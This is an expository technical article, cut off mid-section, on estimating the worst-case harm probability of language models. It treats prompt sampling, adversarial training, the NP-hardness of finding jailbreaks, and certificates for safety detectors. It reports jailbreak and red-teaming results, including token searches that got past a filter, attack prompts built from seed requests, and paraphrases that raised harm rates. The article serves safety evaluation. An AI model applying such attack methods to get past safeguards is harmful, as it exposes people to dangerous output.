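# Estimating worst-case harm in language models by sampling harmful prompts

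## Harmful prompts, risk, and what "worst case" can mean

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model's continuation is called the response. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but models never refuse all of them. Some prompts produce a harmful response only once in many tries. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know the worst response that any prompt could produce. Nobody can try every prompt, so evaluators sample prompts, collect the responses, and infer how bad the rest might be. Most of their methods come from the statistics of rare events. Researchers use "the worst" for several different quantities, so the meaning of a result depends on which quantity they estimated.

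### From a prompt to a harm probability

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks the next token, often by a weighted random draw, and the model computes new scores with that token added to the text. A single different token early on can change everything that follows, so the model can refuse a prompt on one try and fully comply with it on another.

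A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives a token $v$ the probability $Q(v)$, then at temperature $t$ the decoder works with

$$Q^{t}(v) = \frac{Q(v)^{1/t}}{\sum_{w} Q(w)^{1/t}},$$

a formula that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves them alone. A temperature of 2 brings them closer together, to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 pushes them apart, to about 0.99 and 0.01. At temperature 0 the likelier token always wins and the response no longer varies. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

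Many safety tests use only one response per prompt. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that deterministic tests could indicate successful alignment where there was none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests can miss. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, all small by current standards. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose to 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on the greedy test, but its share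 was ten percentage points lower after 10,000 samples.

So the useful thing to know about a prompt is how often it produces harm, rather than whether it did so once. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities the model gives to the possible responses, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The harm probability of the prompt is

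$$H(x) = \Pr_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x,y) = 1\big].$$

Angell and colleagues call this the query risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The judge $h$ is a classifier, usually another language model, that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Changing the cut-off, judge or temperature would change $H(x)$ for the same model and prompt.

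The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts designed to get past a system's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, distinguishes between hazards, attacks and risk. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime. An attack is a technique for bringing the harm about, such as role-play. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. The benchmark starts with a plain harmful request, the seed prompt, and applies a known technique to turn it into an attack prompt. Across eight openly available systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on seed prompts to 18.65% on attack prompts. It fell on three of the eight, perhaps because those systems had learned to recognise jailbreak prompts and refuse them.

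### Averages, losses and adversarial training

Sampling prompts requires a prompt distribution, a rule that gives each possible prompt a probability of being drawn. It might be real user traffic or an even choice among benchmark items. Jones and colleagues asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write requests for dangerous information, and took 100,000 of its outputs. Their distribution is whatever that model tends to write when given that instruction.

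The expectation of a quantity under a distribution $D$, written $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, is its average over all prompts, each weighted by its probability. Evaluators can rarely compute it, since they would need every prompt. They can instead average over a sample, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate that comes close with enough independent draws. Draws are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next. Their probabilities then multiply, so if a share $a$ of prompts is bad, $n$ independent draws miss all the bad prompts with probability $(1-a)^n$.

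Training needs a number to push down. This is the loss, which is high when the model's output is far from what the developer wants. Statisticians call the expected loss the "risk", with no judgement of severity in the word, and ordinary training lowers that. Adversarial training lowers the loss on inputs that someone has altered to make it high. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it, for image classifiers, in the min-max form that later work has kept:

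$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the inner maximum finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most, from an allowed set $S$ of changes that are typically too slight for a person to notice. This is an attack on the classifier. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the parameters so that the loss after the attack is small on average over the data. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no allowed change can fool the classifier on that image. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$, and it fails if the search for $\delta$ stops short of the real maximum.

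### Starting from the harmful response

Language models need a different reading of $y$. An image classifier should go on giving the label $y$ however an attacker alters the image. A chatbot should avoid giving a harmful response $y$ whichever prompt happens to trigger it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, therefore begin with $q(x,y)$, the distribution of prompt-response pairs in natural language, and restrict it to the pairs in which the response is harmful:

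$$\tilde q(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(y)=1\}}{q(h(y)=1)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so harmless pairs drop out. Dividing by the total probability of harmful responses makes what remains add up to 1. (Their judge $h$ looks at the response alone, without the prompt.)

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely prompt-response pairs, each with its own prompt, and 20 of them have a harmful response. Restricting the distribution to those 20 raises the probability of each from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. If 15 of the 20 share the harmful response A and 5 share the harmful response B, we can draw a pair directly, or we can draw the response first, A with probability 3/4 or B with probability 1/4, and then draw one of its prompts at random. Under the second procedure, each pair containing A has probability 3/4 × 1/15 = 1/20,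 as before. The two procedures are equivalent because the restriction doesn't change $q(x \mid y)$, the distribution of prompts given a harmful response.

Sampling a harmful response first, then a prompt that would lead to it, is practical because datasets of harmful responses already exist and a suitable generative model can propose the prompts. Hu and colleagues build a training method, Distributional Adversarial Training, on this procedure. They also see an advantage in its focus on prompts that go naturally with harmful text rather than odd strings that hardly anyone would send. That focus seems right for a limited training budget, but less suitable for claims about the worst case, because $q$ describes language in general and not the model under test. A strange prompt that breaks one particular model may have almost no probability under $\tilde q$.

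### Five quantities in one example

Suppose a model can receive a million different prompts, all equally likely. Ten of them have a harm probability of 0.5, and the other 999,990 have a harm probability of 0.000001. In this example, we can calculate every quantity that is called the "worst case" or mistaken for it.

**The supremum over all prompts** is

$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal{X}} H(x),$$

the smallest number that no prompt's harm probability exceeds, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all permitted prompts. In the example it is 0.5. A developer who asks whether there is any prompt at all, however unlikely, that reliably breaks the model is asking for the supremum. How often people send the prompt makes no difference. If the ten bad prompts were a billion times rarer than the others, the supremum would still be 0.5.

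**The failure rate** is the expected harm probability under a prompt distribution:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[H(x)].$$

The ordinary prompts contribute 999,990 × 0.000001, or about 1, and the ten bad ones contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5. Dividing the total of 6 by a million gives about 0.000006. This figure measures how much harm to expect from ordinary use. A million queries from this distribution would produce about six harmful responses, five of them from the ten bad prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the failure rate at temperature 0, where each prompt either always fails or never does, so $F$ is the share of failing prompts. They give two reasons to care about shares too small to show up in testing. A deployed model may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and the inputs may change, especially when an attacker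 chooses them.

A failure rate is always specific to a particular distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often responses become extremely long or repetitive. They say their probabilities should not be read as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment, because they built the prompt distribution themselves. The same caution applies to a distribution of jailbreaks. The 18.65% that Maple and colleagues report is an average over attacks, so it is not a worst case even though the prompts were hostile.

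**The population robust risk** has a maximum inside an expectation. In the notation of Hu and colleagues it is

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is the robust loss, the largest loss anyone can cause by perturbing a given prompt within the allowed set $\Delta$. For language models, $\Delta$ often contains small shifts in the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, rather than changes of wording. Averaging the robust loss over a finite dataset instead of over $q$ gives the empirical robust risk, which training lowers in practice. Either way, the result is an average of local maxima, which measures how the model performs on average when an attacker can slightly adjust each prompt.

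In the example, suppose the loss is the harm probability, the million prompts form 100,000 groups of ten rewordings, and an attacker can swap any prompt for another in its group. If the ten bad prompts are all in one group, the attacker gains almost nothing and the average stays at about 0.000006. If they are in ten different groups, the attacker can reach a harm probability of 0.5 from a hundred prompts, and the average rises to about 0.000051. Both averages are thousands of times smaller than the supremum. Rewording a real request can greatly change its harm probability. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each request 25 times, with no intent to attack, and for one request to the model Phi-4 the estimated harm probability rose from about one in a million to 0.19 on the worst paraphrase.

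**The worst-query risk** is the largest harm probability among $n$ prompts drawn independently from $D$:

$$W_n = \max_{1 \le i \le n} H(x_i), \qquad x_1, \dots, x_n \sim D.$$

It suits a developer who expects a certain number of queries and wants to know how dangerous the most dangerous of them will be. Unlike the supremum it is a random quantity, since another $n$ draws could give another maximum. Angell and colleagues write down the chance that it passes a threshold $\tau$:

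$$\Pr[W_n > \tau] = 1 - \Pr_{x \sim D}[H(x) \le \tau]^n.$$

In the example, each draw has a 0.99999 probability of missing the ten bad prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts therefore includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1%, and a sample of 100,000 does so with probability of about 63%. If a sample includes none of them, its worst-query risk is 0.000001. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts will nearly always find a maximum that is too low by a factor of 500,000, even after measuring every harm probability in the sample perfectly. Sampling only one response per prompt is slightly worse, since about 99.4% of such tests would find no harm at all.

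**A tail quantile** marks where the most dangerous fraction of prompts begins. Jones and colleagues define $Q_p(n)$ as the threshold that the top $1/n$ of prompts reach:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[H(x) \ge Q_p(n)\big] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

When many prompts share the same harm probability, as they do here, there may be no threshold that exactly a fraction $1/n$ of prompts reach, so one takes the largest value that at least that fraction reach. This value, $Q_p(n)$, is the harm probability of the one-in-$n$ prompt. In the example, it is 0.000001 for $n$ = 1,000 and stays there until $n$ reaches 100,000, where it jumps to 0.5. The quantile is fixed for a given model, judge and distribution, while the worst-query risk $W_n$ varies from sample to sample. The two are closely related, and Jones and colleagues use $Q_p(n)$ to forecast $W_n$. However, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws lands in the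 top $1/n$ of prompts is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, or about 63% for any large $n$, so more than a third of samples can contain nothing from that top fraction.

Quantiles are also used in adversarial training. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) replace the inner maximum with a quantile, so that the model has to withstand most perturbations of an input rather than all of them. They argue that a few rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs when a model is trained for full robustness. The tradeoff is sensible when perturbations are random, but poor when someone is searching for those rare cases.

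*SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms over 901 prompts, uses "worst case" for a tail average, the mean over the worst 5% of outcomes. Tail averages pick up differences that plain averages hide. In that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean harm score, 0.46 and 0.45, but their tail averages were 3.50 and 3.78. But in the million-prompt example, the worst 5% is 50,000 prompts, nearly all of them ordinary, and their average harm probability is about 0.0001.

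Suppose a second model has a harm probability of 0.000006 on each of the million prompts. Its failure rate is the same as the original model's, so a company would count about six harmful responses per million ordinary queries from either one. Someone who has found one of the ten bad prompts gets a harmful response from the original model on about half of their tries. On the second model, every prompt is equally likely to cause harm, and the same person would need about 170,000 tries on average to get a harmful response.

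## Why the worst-case objective cannot be computed exactly

In the million-prompt example, the supremum was easy to read off because we had chosen every harm probability ourselves. For a real model, someone has to find the worst cases. Hu and colleagues train towards an objective that, written for the true distribution of language, is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid h(y)=1)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x \mid y)} \Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

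This keeps the min-max form of adversarial training and takes the average in two steps, over harmful responses and then over the prompts that lead to them. Hu and colleagues call direct optimisation intractable, without a proof, and use Monte Carlo sampling instead. The argument for intractability has four premises:

1. There are far too many prompts to go through one by one.
2. Each prompt needs its own search for a maximum, on a loss with many separate peaks and over tokens, which can't change gradually.
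3. Drawing a prompt that leads to a given response means running the model backwards, and the formula for this contains a constant that nobody can compute.
4. Training changes the model at every step, so the developer has to solve everything again each time.

All four are true, but some are much easier to get round than others.

### Too many prompts

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^20, or about 10^102, different 20-token prompts. A computer checking 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 by now.

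An average doesn't require going through them all. If an evaluator draws $n$ prompts independently and takes one response to each, the typical error of the estimated failure rate $F$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}.$$

The number of possible prompts doesn't appear in this formula. With a true failure rate of 1% and 10,000 draws, the typical error is about a tenth of a percentage point, whether there are a million possible prompts or 10^102. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

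Sampling works poorly when failures are so rare that a sample will usually contain none. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

The supremum is harder still, because a single prompt can determine it. Suppose one of $N$ prompts is bad, and an evaluator can only submit prompts and read the responses, with no hint about where to look. Trying $n$ different prompts finds the bad one with probability $n/N$. To do better, the evaluator has to use knowledge of how the model works.

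### A maximum for every prompt

For images, attackers use the gradient to find the small change to the pixels that raises the loss fastest. They make that change, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Because a neural network's loss has many peaks (the problem is "non-convex"), this procedure, called gradient ascent, can stop at a peak lower than the maximum.

Text adds a second difficulty, since there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. However, the list of numbers that represents a token, called its embedding, can vary smoothly. Hu and colleagues let the perturbation $\delta$ change the embeddings directly, so that gradient ascent works again. This is a continuous relaxation: it replaces a problem about separate points with one about the whole space around them. If the allowed region is wide enough to include the embeddings of the real alternatives, then

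$$\max_{\text{real prompts}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \max_{\text{all embeddings}} \mathcal{L} \;\ge\; \text{the loss that gradient ascent reaches}.$$

Gradient ascent gives a lower bound on the relaxed maximum, but that bound may be above or below the loss of the worst real prompt. Suppose the worst real prompt has a loss of 0.5 and the worst point in embedding space has a loss of 0.9. The ascent might stop at 0.3, which is less than an attacker could cause with ordinary text, or it might reach 0.8 at a point that matches no text.

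Hu and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation and control its strength only through the number of ascent steps. The "maximum" in their training is therefore whatever loss the ascent reaches in those steps. I would accept this in training, where practice attacks that are stronger than real ones do little harm, but it doesn't measure the worst case.

The alternative is to search over real tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran such a search on 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, protected by a filter for odd-looking text. A response counted as a success if it contained none of ten stock refusal phrases. The search succeeded on 88.0% of the requests within 100 steps and on 99.3% within 500, so stopping at 100 steps would have counted 12% of the requests as safe when a longer search succeeded on nearly all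 of them. The success rate at 100 steps fell to 42.7% when the search chose its candidate tokens using gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes rather than large ones like swapping a whole token.

The same search did much worse against defences that randomly alter the prompt. Models still refused between 62% and 88% of the requests, depending on the model and the defence. Chen and colleagues don't believe these figures, because the randomness obstructs the search, which probably misses many prompts that would work.

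### Running the model backwards

A language model gives the probability of a response to a prompt. To go the other way, we need Bayes' rule:

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, q(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(y \mid x')\, q(x')}.$$

The denominator, called the normalising constant, is the total probability of the response $y$ over all prompts. For 20-token prompts, it is a sum of 10^102 terms. It is also an average of $q(y \mid x')$ over prompts, but estimating it by random sampling is impractical because any particular long response is so improbable.

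But it's possible to sample from $q(x \mid y)$ without knowing the constant. When we compare two prompts, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{q(x_1 \mid y)}{q(x_2 \mid y)} = \frac{q(y \mid x_1)\, q(x_1)}{q(y \mid x_2)\, q(x_2)}.$$

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Wu and Hilton use in one of their estimators, needs only such ratios. At each step it proposes a small change to the current prompt and uses the ratio to decide whether to accept it. If it runs for long enough, it visits each prompt in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. The main obstacle is how long this takes. If the prompts that lead to $y$ are few and far apart, the algorithm may never reach them.

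No sampler can efficiently generate text that satisfies a given condition in every case. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that generating such text can take exponentially many queries to a language model, because queries about shorter pieces of text don't reveal which text satisfies the condition. Even when the model is trivially simple and the text is easy to check, generating it can be computationally hard. Hu and colleagues use an approximation, a diffusion language model that can fill in a missing prompt when given the response.

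Hu and colleagues need to run the model backwards because of how they choose their prompts. Finding the supremum of $H(x)$ alone doesn't require $q(x \mid y)$.

### A model that keeps changing

Chen and colleagues report that their 100-step search took about 660 seconds per request on average. Hu and colleagues train models, including the Llama-3-8B that Chen and colleagues also used, on 1,600 generated prompts. At 660 seconds each, searching once for every prompt would take about 12 days on a single processor, and each parameter update would make the results outdated. Gradient ascent on embeddings is popular in training partly because it avoids these long searches.

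When the model changes, though, the developer only has to find the maximum again. The distribution $q$ describes natural language, so it stays the same, and prompts already drawn from it remain valid. A single update also changes the model very little, so the last perturbation is probably a good place to start the next search. Chen and colleagues used a similar shortcut, starting the search on each request from the result for the previous one. Without it, their success rate fell from 88.0% to 36.0%.

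Changes to the model during training thus multiply the computation that training requires, but they don't add a new kind of difficulty. They don't affect the evaluation of a finished model.

### Proofs of hardness

In machine-learning papers, "intractable" usually means that nobody knows a practical method. Complexity theory uses more precise terms, in which a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a fast method can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, but nobody has proved it.

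In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of deciding whether any input within given limits makes a neural network produce an output within given limits. They considered networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input $v$ into $\max(0, v)$. They argued that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into such a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

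To translate it, write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not c" with $1-c$. For a clause with the three terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, the network computes

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, all three terms of the example clause are 0, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The network adds the results for all $m$ clauses, so its output can reach $m$ only if some input satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding the network's highest output could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem fast.

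Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof: it gave no limit on how many digits the input might need, and it didn't properly force real-valued inputs to act as true or false. They repaired both and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for deciding whether the single output of such a network stays below a threshold for every allowed input, which is closer to safety testing. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLUs. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verification with these functions is at least as hard, but its exact complexity class is still an open question.

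Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the closest result for prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Given a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), a query and a desired answer, they ask whether adding some text before the query can bring the loss on that answer down to a given level. The length of the added text can't exceed a fixed power of the answer's length. They prove that this problem is NP-complete and that finding the best text is NP-hard. Greedy decoding doesn't make it easier. They developed the theory for prompts that improve a model's performance, but if the desired answer is harmful, the same problem is a search for a jailbreak.

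*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether there is any input that a text-classifying transformer, such as a judge, classifies as "yes". For an idealised transformer with no limit on input length, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Real systems have both a length limit and fixed-precision numbers, and either one makes the question decidable, though still very hard.

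Hardness can also depend on what we compute from the same model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes a simple model for which drawing a response and calculating the probability of any given response are both fast, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard.

These theorems are about the worst case over models. Yu and colleagues build a special transformer from a 3-SAT problem, and a chatbot trained on ordinary text might be much easier to analyse. A model that refused every request would need no search at all. Katz and colleagues tested their own method on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a naive check would split into 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Their method still proved several safety properties because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter, so a huge number of cases isn't enough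 to rule out an exact answer. Today's language models are far larger, though, and I wouldn't expect the same method to work on them.

NP-hardness also doesn't protect a model from attackers. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, while the developer needs to know that none exists, which a single example can't show. Chen and colleagues found a working prompt for every request they tried on three undefended models.

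### Finding a bad prompt and estimating its probability

Wu and Hilton give an example in which finding a prompt that causes a failure is infeasible, but estimating the failure's probability is easy. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, and one particular hash counts as the failure. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. But the function behaves as if it picked one of the 2^256 possible strings at random, so the probability of failure is about 2^-256, or 10^-77.

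If there are 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, as in the earlier example, and each has a 10^-77 chance of causing the failure, about 10^25 of them should cause it. The supremum of the harm probability is then almost certainly 1, even though nobody could produce a prompt that demonstrates it. Random sampling would return zero, as would any method that has to find a failure before it can estimate the rate. Wu and Hilton note that this includes importance sampling.

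The estimate relies on knowing how the function works and assuming that its outputs look random. This assumption is very plausible for SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to behave that way. For a trained language model, someone would have to find a comparable assumption and defend it.

Conversely, finding a bad prompt can be easy but reveal little about the failure rate. If all 10^102 prompts were equally likely, finding one on which the model always failed would prove only that the failure rate is at least 10^-102.

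### The price of a guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a result. Chen and colleagues produce certificates by random smoothing, which requires only samples from a system, not access to its internals. In principle, they could certify a chatbot's responses, but they say this may remain difficult in practice. They instead certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to label each request as safe or unsafe. Their certificate guarantees that the detector will still flag a harmful request after an attacker replaces up to $d$ of the request's tokens.

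The system makes many noisy copies of a request $x$. In the simpler of its two main versions, it masks each token with probability $\beta$. Another model tries to restore the text, and the detector labels the result. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the detector labels a noisy copy unsafe. The system flags the request if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens to make a new request $x'$. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise masks all $d$ of them, and the noisy copies of $x'$ then look exactly like noisy copies of $x$. The other copies make up a share $1-\beta^d$. At worst, the detector flags all of those for the original request and none of them for the altered one. Therefore

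$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the detector flags 99.5% of the noisy copies, replacing two tokens still leaves at least 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005 of the copies flagged. This is above the threshold of 0.000046 that Chen and colleagues use, so the system still flags the request. With three replacements, the bound is 0.995 − 0.999, which is below zero and guarantees nothing.

Nobody knows $g(x)$ exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies and use a lower limit with 99% confidence. Certifying more replacements requires a higher limit, which takes more copies. If the detector flags all of 10,000 copies, the limit is about 0.99954, enough to certify three replacements. Certifying four requires $g(x)$ to be above 0.9999, and a million copies with no misses are enough to establish that. They used a million copies for each of 50 harmful requests, for every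 combination of detector and noise that they tested. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 processors.

When the noise replaced tokens with random ones instead of masking them, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the detector. With Llama-3-8B, the average was 1.54, but it rose to 6.41 in a separate test with stronger noise. That test left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged and added padding at the end, and its guarantee covered replacements only in the rest of the request and the padding.

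These numbers depend heavily on the very low threshold, which makes the system flag a request if about five noisy copies in 100,000 look unsafe. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average to zero for both types of noise. A low threshold could cause false alarms on harmless requests. The threshold was chosen using a set of harmless prompts, but the false-alarm rate wasn't measured on a separate set.

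The limit exists partly because the requests are short. By the paper's count, replacing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning altogether, so a certificate for an accurate detector couldn't cover much more than two replacements.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token request has about 3 trillion variants that replace up to two tokens. Covering all of them with a million samples takes far less work than checking each one. But a simple rewording often changes more than two tokens, and the guarantee doesn't cover adding or deleting even one.

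## Plain random sampling and what zero failures prove

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw prompts at random, take one response to each, and count the harmful ones. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent draws from the prompt distribution $D$, and $y_i$ is the sampled response to $x_i$, the Monte Carlo estimate is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i).$$

For a given prompt, the expected value of $h(x_i, y_i)$ is the harm probability $H(x_i)$. The average of $H(x_i)$ over the prompt distribution is the failure rate $F$, so the expected value of $\hat F$ is also $F$. This makes $\hat F$ an unbiased estimate, meaning it would be right on average over many repeated tests. A single test can still be far off. With $n = 1$, for example, the estimate is unbiased but is always either 0 or 1.

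The typical error of $\hat F$ is $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, as the previous section explained. For rare failures it is more useful to compare this error with $F$ itself:

$$\frac{1}{F}\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nF}}.$$

The product $nF$ is the expected number of failures in the sample, so the relative error depends on how many failures the test finds. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which requires 10,000 draws at a failure rate of 1% and 100 million at a rate of one in a million.

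### When nothing fails

A test with no failures gives an estimate of zero. Putting that zero into the error formula gives an error of zero as well, as if 20 harmless responses had settled the matter. A better approach is to ask which failure rates would make a clean sample surprising. All $n$ draws pass with probability $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for the failure rate gives

$$F_{\text{up}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

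where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the upper bound is 0.000998, or about one in a thousand. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have turned up at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. But the bound still allows nearly 1,000 failures per million prompts, and a model that fails on 100 of every million would pass the same test about 74% of the time. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes about 3 million clean draws.

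The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate is, at least 95% of such tests will give a bound at or above it. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's rate is under 0.001. That probability would also depend on how plausible such rates were before the test.

When there are some failures, evaluators often use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the harm probability of a single prompt. If $k$ of $n$ independent draws fail, the lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ are the solutions of

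$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

with $\alpha$ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. At a failure rate of $p_L$, seeing $k$ or more failures would be a 2.5% fluke, and at $p_U$, so would seeing $k$ or fewer. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give an interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018, a nearly fourfold range. With no failures the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 3,000 clean draws that is 0.0012 instead of 0.0010, because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.

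The interval is valid when the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plot it for one prompt as responses accumulate. At a temperature of 0.7, no harmful response appeared and the lower limit stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1, four harmful responses appeared, and the limits jumped at each one. Someone who watches such a plot and stops just before the next jump will report a bound that is too low more often than the stated confidence allows.

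### Why no sample size bounds the supremum

Zero failures give an upper bound on the failure rate but no similar bound on the supremum, the harm probability of the worst prompt, however many prompts the evaluator draws.

Suppose the evaluator plans $n$ draws. Model A never gives a harmful response. Model B behaves in exactly the same way, except on a small set of prompts with a total probability of $1/(10n)$, where it always fails. The supremum is 0 for A and 1 for B. The probability that $n$ draws include at least one prompt from the bad set is

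$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{10n}\Big)^n < \frac{1}{10}.$$

More than 90% of the time, then, the two models produce identical test results.

If a procedure computes an upper bound on the supremum from the results of $n$ draws and is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible model, it must return 1 for model B at least 95% of the time. The results for A and B differ in fewer than 10% of tests, so it must also return 1 for model A at least 85% of the time, even though A is perfectly harmless and a bound of 1 requires no testing. If B's bad set has a probability of $1/(1000n)$ instead, the 85% rises to 94.9%. Drawing more prompts doesn't help, because for any new $n$ there is another model B with a smaller bad set.

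None of this contradicts the bound on the failure rate. Model B's failure rate is $1/(10n)$, well under $3/n$.

To bound the supremum, an evaluator must assume something that rules out model B, for example that similar prompts have similar harm probabilities. That particular assumption is hard to defend, because innocent rewording greatly changed the harm probability in the paraphrasing experiment by Angell and colleagues.

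A lower bound on the worst-case harm probability is much easier to establish than an upper bound. If one prompt yields 50 harmful responses in 100 tries, the Clopper–Pearson interval puts its harm probability above 0.39, and the supremum over all prompts is at least as high. An evaluator who picks the worst-looking prompt out of many should calculate the interval from new responses, because the prompt may have looked worst partly by luck.

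### More prompts or more responses

An evaluator can sample at two levels, drawing prompts from the distribution and then drawing responses to each prompt. With $m$ prompts and $r$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate (the square of its typical error) is

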